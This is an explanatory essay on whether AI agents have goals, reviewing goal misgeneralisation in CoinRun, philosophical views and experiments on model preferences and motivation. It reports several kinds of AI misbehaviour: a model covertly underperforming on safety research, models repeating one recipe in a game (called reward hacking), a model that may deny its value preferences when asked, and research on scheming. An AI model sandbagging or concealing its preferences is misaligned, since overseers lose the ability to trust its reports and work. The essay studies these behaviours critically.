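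In the training levels, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so training did not favour going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but appeared to pursue the wrong goal. KataGo's lost rings were a different kind of failure, because KataGo was still playing to win but misjudged the position.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so counting coins can hide the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents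 trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

A subgoal can also come to look like a final goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

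It may even be wrong to look for a single goal. In the CoinRun network, the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to favour a particular location.

### A ladder of autonomy

Running to the right is a goal only in a weak sense, since the agent did not choose it and could not give it up. People have more control over their goals. Suppose a manager asks an employee to cut the company's travel costs. She can pursue this goal as given, and she can form subgoals, such as finding out which trips cost most. If the manager offers her two projects, she can choose between them or propose one that nobody had thought of. She can also change what she values for its own sake, for example by deciding that her career matters less to her than it used to.

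| Ability | AlphaZero | Present-day language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a given goal | Yes | Yes |
| Forming subgoals | In a limited way | Yes |
| Choosing among offered goals | No | Yes, when someone asks it to |
| Inventing goals | No | Yes, at least to serve a request |
| Revising final goals | No | Not lastingly, without more training |

AlphaZero plays to win, a goal its programmers gave it. Leela's similar network can give up a knight to prepare a checkmate on its next turn, a simple case of using one thing as a means to another. But AlphaZero can't aim for anything other than winning. It can't decide to let a child win, as a chess teacher can, and it has no input through which anyone could ask it to.

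A language-model agent gets its immediate goal from a prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that break an objective into subgoals, write and test code across several files, and try again when a plan fails. An agent can also choose between tasks, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent these choices are. An agent asked to find a problem worth working on can suggest one that nobody had mentioned, but this goal still serves the request.

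Revising final goals is the hardest step. An agent can abandon a plan or refuse a request, but its lasting tendencies are in its weights, which normally change only when developers train it again. This could change, since van Duijn and colleagues list further training among the ways to give an agent memory.

These abilities don't have to develop in this order. A model might invent an excellent goal and be unable to achieve it. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, and that language models score higher on pursuing objectives than on acting independently. Another philosopher, Patrick Butlin, distinguishes being an agent from having desires. A system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired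 a coherent set of them through learning. Many language-model agents arguably meet the standard for agency, but most don't meet the standard for desires because designers specify their goals.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Dennett's view of chess programs applies to goals as well as beliefs. On this view, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it pursues that goal. The CoinRun agent shows why this is attractive. A list of button presses would predict its behaviour in only one level, but "it is trying to reach the end" predicts its behaviour in thousands, including levels it has never seen. "It is trying to get the coin" predicts equally well while the coin is at the end of the level, but less well when the coin is moved elsewhere.

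Langosco and colleagues turn a similar idea into a test. Let τ be the path that a system takes. They say that it acts in a goal-directed way if, on average over such paths,

*p*_agent(τ) > *p*_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the path's probability if the system is a "device" that isn't optimising anything, averaged over many possible devices.

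Block's story about Jones, who copies one chess grandmaster's moves against another, suggests an objection to Dennett. Someone watching one board could predict Jones's moves very well by supposing that he is trying to trap his opponent's queen, but the plan belongs to the other grandmaster. Dennett's supporters can answer that the predictions must stay accurate when circumstances change. If the other grandmaster leaves, Jones's moves will no longer make sense as part of that plan. This is a good answer, but it makes goals harder to establish, because supposing that a system has a goal may predict its behaviour well in every case so far and fail in the next.

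Goldstein and Levinstein apply both this view and its main rival to language models. They argue that a model needs internal representations and stable dispositions to act in order to have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether the models' behaviour is stable enough.

They regard coding agents as striking evidence in favour, since it is natural to explain what an agent does by its beliefs about the code and its desire to satisfy the user. They also give three reasons for caution. Users specify the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's dispositions come from several sources (pretraining, later training, and the developer's and user's instructions) with no clear order of priority. The memory problem is partly an engineering one, because a harness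 can store notes for later sessions. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as serving one goal. One response is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent that plays chess with you wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. This second response needs independent support, since almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. Predicting something surprising would help, such as when a model will say things it internally represents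 as false.

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended the rival view that a belief or desire is an internal state that plays the right part in producing behaviour. If they are right, researchers could look for goals inside the network. The taxi model's goal compass is a small example, but the destination came from the input, so the compass does not show that the model had a goal of its own.

### Does a chatbot only play characters?

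In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot's apparent goals belong to a character it plays. The model's training text contains an enormous number of characters, and a prompt that describes a helpful assistant leads it to continue the text as such an assistant would. A different conversation can lead it to play a rejected lover or a rogue AI. They call the model a simulator and argue that it has no goals, though the characters it simulates can appear to have them.

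Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot in the same role need not have chosen an object, because it only has to give answers that fit the earlier ones. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is no more firmly committed to a character than to an object. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that a chatbot, unlike an actor, has no goals of its own behind the role.

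This describes the pretrained models they were discussing better than it describes today's agents. They acknowledge that a chatbot could choose an object and record it in a hidden monologue. Models that write out their working before they answer can do the same with plans. Later training also matters, because when developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, they reinforce whatever solves the problem, whether or not a character in a novel would have done it.

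Shanahan and colleagues also concede that the distinction begins to look "a little moot" once role-play affects the world, for example through email. If an agent spends hours carrying out a character's plan, anyone predicting its next step should consider the character's goals. The network itself may still not have those goals, since it could play another character tomorrow. They could belong to the network, prompt and harness together, much as understanding belongs to the whole room in the systems reply to Searle.

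### Does a goal need a living body?

Barandiaran and Almendros think that a goal of one's own requires more than any of this. On their account, a system is an autonomous agent only if it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** its own activity produces and maintains it as something distinct from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what counts as good or bad for it follows from what it needs to keep going.
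- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and adjusts them to suit those needs.

Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism continually builds its parts and the membrane around them. Sugar is good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks, because the bacterium would fall apart without food. A language model does not produce itself, and answering a question normally leaves its weights unchanged. People decide what counts as a good answer. The model also usually waits for a prompt, although Barandiaran and Almendros say it fails the third condition only partially. They call it a "library-that-talks" and think it can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having purposes of its own.

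They acknowledge that philosophers who regard the mind as a kind of information processing could comfortably call language models agents. They consider this too generous, because it doesn't distinguish reaching for a bicycle from being blown towards it by the wind.

The strength of their account is that it explains how something can matter to a system. Nothing happens to AlphaZero if it loses. However, people often pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and a hunger striker pursues one that may kill her. A defender could say that such goals developed out of the needs of a living body, but that would explain only where they came from. The hunger striker can still plan, make sacrifices and change her mind for the sake of a goal that conflicts with those needs. The account therefore seems to describe one important source of goals rather than everything that could count as a goal. It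 also doesn't clearly rule out machines, since a machine that maintained and repaired itself might meet all three conditions.

### Goals that come from outside

Many of these arguments rely on the fact that someone else gave the system its goals. But people did not choose their first goals either. Evolution gave us hunger and an interest in sex, and parents and teachers trained us to care about honesty or good marks. If goals that came from outside didn't count as our own, nobody would have goals of their own. Langosco and colleagues compare evolution with the training of their agents. Evolution selects for the number of surviving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food or love, which went along with having descendants in the past.

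The tendencies that a model acquires in training resemble values learned in childhood, while the instructions in a prompt are more like orders from an employer. We don't usually think that an order becomes someone's own goal just because they carry it out, but we do think this of values that they learned as a child and still hold. Such values seem to be the person's own because they last when nobody is giving orders, fit together with the person's other goals and can change when the person reflects on them. A model's tendencies could have some of these features without the others, and experiments can test for each one separately.

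### Sutton on rewards and goals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2025, *Richard Sutton*) that language models lack goals, while systems that learn from rewards have them. He doesn't consider predicting the next token a substantive goal because it doesn't involve changing the outside world (Web Directions, *Richard Sutton*). He added that without a goal "there's no right thing to say" (StationLM, *Dwarkesh Podcast* transcript). In reinforcement learning, the reward indicates whether the system did the right thing.

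This is a fair description of pretraining. A network that predicts a page of text cannot change the page, and it learns what people wrote rather than what works. But language models are later trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so by Sutton's standard they have received feedback on whether they achieved something. CoinRun also shows that a system trained with a reward may not learn the intended goal, so knowing how a system was trained is not enough to know what it pursues.

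Sutton's earlier view also counts against drawing so sharp a line. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, in 2016 he adopted Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to see it as having one. On this view, how a system was trained is irrelevant, and a coding agent has a goal if its behaviour is easiest to understand as an attempt to fix a bug.

Sutton's objection that language models stop learning is stronger. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is too complex for any agent to capture, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. An agent with fixed weights can adapt within a session, but it cannot build up new values from years of experience as a person can. AlphaZero learned from rewards, but it has the same limitation once its training ends.

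### Why pursuing many goals requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different goals must contain a model of its environment. This world model is a set of estimates of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world will move from state *s* to state *s*′ if the agent takes action *a*. The proof does not depend on what makes a goal the agent's own. The Othello probes tested for less, only the current state of the board.

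The proof shows how to work out these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens, and having it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, moving left for "at most *r*" or right for "more than *r*". It can't control whether a push succeeds, so the best it can do is pick the more likely outcome.

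If *r* is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times, so a perfect robot moves right. If *r* is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times, so it moves left. The observer tries each value of *r*, sees the robot switch sides between 6 and 7, and concludes that a single push succeeds with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. The observer can learn this from the robot's choices alone, without ever seeing the door open.

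Real agents make mistakes, especially when the two outcomes are about equally likely. Richens and colleagues therefore assume only that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, for all goals with up to *n* steps. They prove that the error in the estimated probability, *P̂*, is then at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if *P* is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Agents that can handle longer goals must contain more accurate models, but the goals need about a hundred times as many steps to make this limit ten times smaller. The limit is loose for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the error could be almost five times as large as *P*, so an agent can do well without having learned how likely such events are.

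The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can always see which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Chess breaks the last assumption, because pawns can't move backwards. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that the random ones succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

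The assumption about competence is still demanding, since a real agent may be excellent at some long goals and very poor at others. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. It is not known whether anything similar would work for an agent that uses the internet.

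More basically, the theorem shows that the agent contains the information, but not how the agent stores it or whether it plans with it. A gigantic table like Block's, but with a good action for every goal and every history, would meet the assumptions, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it in the same way. Interventions like those on the Othello network are better evidence that a system uses a model. The recovered probabilities also leave out some facts about causes. If two features of the world change together, the probabilities may not show which one affects the other.

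An agent that only looks one step ahead doesn't need a world model. To open a door in one step, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent that is good at many long goals does need a world model, even if someone else supplies all its goals. It can therefore meet this condition for understanding its world without having any goals of its own.

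## Experiments on the goals models choose

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had 175 people and five language models play a game in which they could choose among six goals. Each model played 50 times. Choosing among offered goals is the middle step on the ladder of autonomy.

### Choosing which potion to brew

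Players play an apprentice alchemist who can brew six potions. Each potion needs two or four ingredients, added in the right order. On each turn the player picks a potion, then its ingredients, and sees whether the flask fills or stays empty. The player chooses from four ingredients and can't repeat any, so a two-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient one has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Some potions use other potions as ingredients, so one recipe can help a player find another.

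Players were first told to try each potion twice. They then had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. In a surprise test at the end, they had to brew each potion four times, along with two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. The human players got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so they did most of their learning for its own sake.

| Player | Right while learning | Right in the test | Right on new potions | Chose the same potion again | Entropy of choices |
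|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 15% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 9% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 4% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 10% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 6% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 4% | 35% | 1.41 |

Centaur is a model that its developers trained further on psychology experiments so that it would imitate people. The last column measures how widely a player spread their choices:

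entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion *i*. The entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. A player who divided their turns evenly among five potions would score 1.61, slightly less than the average person.

People explored the possible ingredient orders, many of them systematically, and after finding several recipes they tended to rehearse them in rotation. They scored higher in the test than during learning because the learning turns included their failed attempts.

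GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and kept using it. That made them look better than people during learning, but each had a median test score of only 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. The term seems harsh, since the prompt asked the models which potion they would like to create, and nobody had asked them to learn all the recipes. But people could also have kept using one recipe and mostly didn't, so the result shows that these two models had little tendency to explore when nothing required it.

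Gemini came closest to people. It repeated potions about as often as they did, had a similar preference for the easier ones, and learned nearly every recipe. However, its runs varied much less than people did. On all the measures combined, every model's runs were further from the nearest person than people were from one another.

The comparison of variety is not entirely fair, because 50 runs of one model are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 people. The comparison matters if researchers want to use a model in place of a group of human volunteers, one of the practices that worried Molinaro and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model has goals of its own.

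Claude's low scores may have reflected the setting more than its preferences. It favoured the first potion on the list in every run and rarely found a recipe. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the rules the same, its success rate during learning rose from 7% to 45%. When they used invented words instead, the rate was 17%.

Other changes made less difference. Asking models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's test score from 22% to 32% and Qwen3's from 19% to 38%, both still well below people's scores. Telling models to act like students in a psychology study did not make them behave much more like people. GPT-5.4, which played the original online version through a web browser, got 27% right during learning and 18% in the test. It often repeated the same potion and ingredients even when they had failed.

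Another experiment used a fishing game, in which players fill a net with one kind of animal and lose the contents if they switch to another. People tend to stay with their first choice even after a better one appears. Gemini and Qwen3 had about the same bias as people, and GPT-5 had a stronger one. Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

The main limit of the potion game is that the experimenters supplied all six goals, so it could not show whether a model would invent another, such as finding the shortest way to learn all the recipes. GPT-5 also played with its reasoning set to the minimum, and newer models might behave differently. Gemini's results already show that not all language models repeat one recipe.

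### What models report about their motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o, rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks from 0 to 100. The models tended to rate explaining code high and rated counting to a billion low, and they gave similar ratings when asked again. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and do it. The models tended to pick the task they had rated higher. When they picked the same task both times a pair was offered, they had rated it an average of 12 points higher than the other task.

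The models also did better work on tasks they rated higher, as judged by another language model, but the correlation was only 0.33. Difficulty might explain much of this correlation, since a model that doesn't lack drive can still rate an impossible task low and do it badly. The tasks included physical actions and illegal requests, and the models explained some of their low ratings by saying they were unable to do the task.

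To test whether motivation affects the work, Nahum and colleagues added a sentence before each task, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward or a statement that the task was probably too difficult and there was "no point in trying hard". Encouraging sentences raised the ratings but did not reliably improve the work, while discouraging ones lowered both the ratings and the quality of the work. This is weaker evidence of motivation than it looks, because telling a model that there is no point in trying is close to telling it not to try, and developers train these models to follow instructions.

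The models' ratings may also reflect what people write about work. For 60 of the tasks, 162 people estimated how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the estimates for people and 0.39 with those for AI. Participants expected a typical person, but not a typical AI system, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models rated this task highly, although they could not have done it. Nahum and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had motivation, not that it exists as a state inside them.

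### Turning choices into a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the bolder claim that language models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. Then they tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale, called utility.

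On this scale, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, about 69% for 0.5 and about 84% for 1.

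Suppose a model chooses saving a library over getting a parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over $10 in cash 69% of the time. If every variance is one half, the denominator is 1, so the library must be 1 unit above the parrot on the scale and the parrot 0.5 above the cash. That puts the library 1.5 units above the cash, which predicts that the model will choose the library over the cash Φ(1.5) ≈ 93% of the time, a choice we did not use to build the scale. If it does, one scale explains all three results. If it usually takes the cash, its preferences are circular and no such scale can fit them.

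The scale fitted larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with 25% if choices were random. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

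Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve for the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, saving ten lives in the first is worth as much as saving one in the second, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues add that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

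### How stable the preferences are

The models in that study had to choose one of two options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries but let it say that it had no preference, which it did for every pair. When they removed this option, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. Someone who has to choose between two identical cups may always take the one on the left without valuing it more, and GPT-4o's ranking could be a similar habit. But GPT-4o may also have learned in training that neutrality is the acceptable answer, so its neutral replies don't prove that it values all lives equally.

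Mazeika and colleagues had found that preferences stayed similar under translation and small changes of wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change by varying the task the model was doing when it chose. Five models chose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but on average 61% of them moved significantly up or down between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

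When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. When it was working on the video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings it did so for none. In a related experiment on how a Llama model ranked countries, rewording the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, while changing the job made a significant difference in 37%.

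A model writing a Reddit post might choose what suits the post rather than what it prefers. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to tell which was happening. If the model chooses what suits the post, the choices belong to a character it is playing, and the question of what the model itself prefers may have no answer.

A coherent preference should also hold when the preferred option improves. Someone who would rather have a new park than a new library should still want the park if it gets bigger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model passed for a given outcome and statement if it never chose a better version over the statement less often than a worse one. Across 16 set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with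 reasoning switched on, passed 80.1% of the time.

Larger models were not always more coherent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 74.3%. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 tested.

This test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the six steps from worst to best counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a dip at about 8% of the steps would be enough to produce a pass rate of 59.5%. The models generally chose the better versions more often, so they seem to have preferences, though rough ones. The results don't support the claim that larger models are always more coherent.

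### Whether preferences affect what models do

A preference is more like a goal if it leads a model to work for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without being told which version had produced them.

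Excluding ties, the judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. The models did respond to some outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat the version with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

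If the models simply didn't believe in the sponsor, the harmful outcomes should have made no difference either. A better explanation may be that training has taught models to hold back from harmful projects, while their ranking of other outcomes affects little except their answers to questions about it. Someone who cared ten times as much about lives in one country as in another would presumably work harder to save lives in the first.

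Something similar may happen outside invented competitions. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop in quality was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

### Systems that set themselves tasks

The people in the potion game decided for themselves what was worth learning, and some engineers have tried to build systems that do the same. One approach rewards an agent for learning progress, which means getting better at predicting what will happen. Molinaro and other colleagues concluded in 2024 that this kind of progress also drives people's choice of goals.

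Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, used this idea in a text game where water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed baby animals. Their system has three parts. One language model predicts the result of each action. Another reads what has happened so far and writes hypotheses in plain English, which go into the first model's prompt. The third part, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, explores the game and looks for events that will help to improve the hypotheses. One version of its reward for an event is

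*r* = |ln *P*_old − ln *P*_new|

where *P*_old and *P*_new are the probabilities that the predictor gives the event under the old and new hypotheses. Suppose the system adds the hypothesis that water makes seeds grow, and the predicted probability that a watered seed will grow rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Rewarding surprise, −ln *P*, is simpler than rewarding progress, but it has the known weakness that an agent could collect rewards forever by tossing a coin. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so every toss would give a reward of about 0.69. If the agent were rewarded for progress instead, it would get nothing from the coin and would have to look elsewhere for reward.

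Self-play offers another way. *Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), applies it to programming problems, with one language model in two roles. As the proposer, the model might write a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to get the correct output, and the model, now as the solver, has to work out that output without running anything. In other problems, the solver has to find a missing input or write the program itself. It earns a reward for a correct answer. If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

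1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer therefore receives a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. It receives the most for problems that the solver can only just manage. The problems have to change as the solver improves, whereas AlphaZero keeps playing the same game against an opponent that improves along with it.

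| System | What it chooses | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its moves | The game, and winning as the aim |
| A model in the potion game | Which potion to brew | The six potions and their recipes |
| The agent rewarded for progress | What to try in its game | The game and the formula for the reward |
| Absolute Zero | Which problems to pose | The programming language, the kinds of problem, the checker and both rewards |

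These systems invent or select their own subgoals, but people decide what counts as success. The agent in the plant game can't choose to pursue a large garden instead of better predictions. In one version, Levy and colleagues also sorted the possible events into six types by hand, so that the agent earned rewards for progress on a type of event rather than on each event separately.

People did not choose to be curious either, but they care about other things too. Someone can abandon an interesting puzzle because a friend needs help. An agent with a single reward has nothing to weigh against it and cannot decide that the reward is a poor guide to what is worth doing.

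### Agents left without a task

Stefan Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task. He ran agents based on six leading models, 18 times in total, in a harness that kept calling the model and let it store memories. The agents settled into three patterns. Some carried out projects over many cycles, some investigated their own thought processes, and some developed theories about their own nature. Several models followed the same pattern in every run.

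Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when it let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other freely. Their conversations usually turned to consciousness and often became spiritual in tone.

The regularity suggests that models have lasting tendencies that no user's request explains. But the agents still had some outside direction. People wrote the harness that kept them running and told them in the prompt that they had no task, and a model could continue such a prompt with what its training text would lead a reader to expect of an AI left to itself. To find out whether an agent cares about its project, one could interrupt it with an unrelated request and see whether it returns to the project afterwards. One could also offer it something else it tends to choose and see whether it would give that up to continue.

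### A warning from ape-language research

Transcripts of agents left alone are easy to over-interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and the bird separately. Later, Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made, so they had been giving him the answers without noticing, as people had with Clever Hans.

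Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has repeated three mistakes from that period. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, attribute human traits to the system too readily, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. Summerfield and colleagues criticize the quality of the evidence and leave open whether models scheme.

The same caution applies to milder claims about goals. When an agent spends its free time writing about its own nature, a reader may see a deep interest where there are only words that fit the situation, as with Washoe and the swan. To test this, an experimenter could give the same model a prompt that never mentions AI and describes, for example, a gardener with a free afternoon. If the agent then wrote about gardening, its interest in its own nature probably came from the first prompt. If it still kept returning to its own nature, that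 would be better evidence that the interest belonged to the model.
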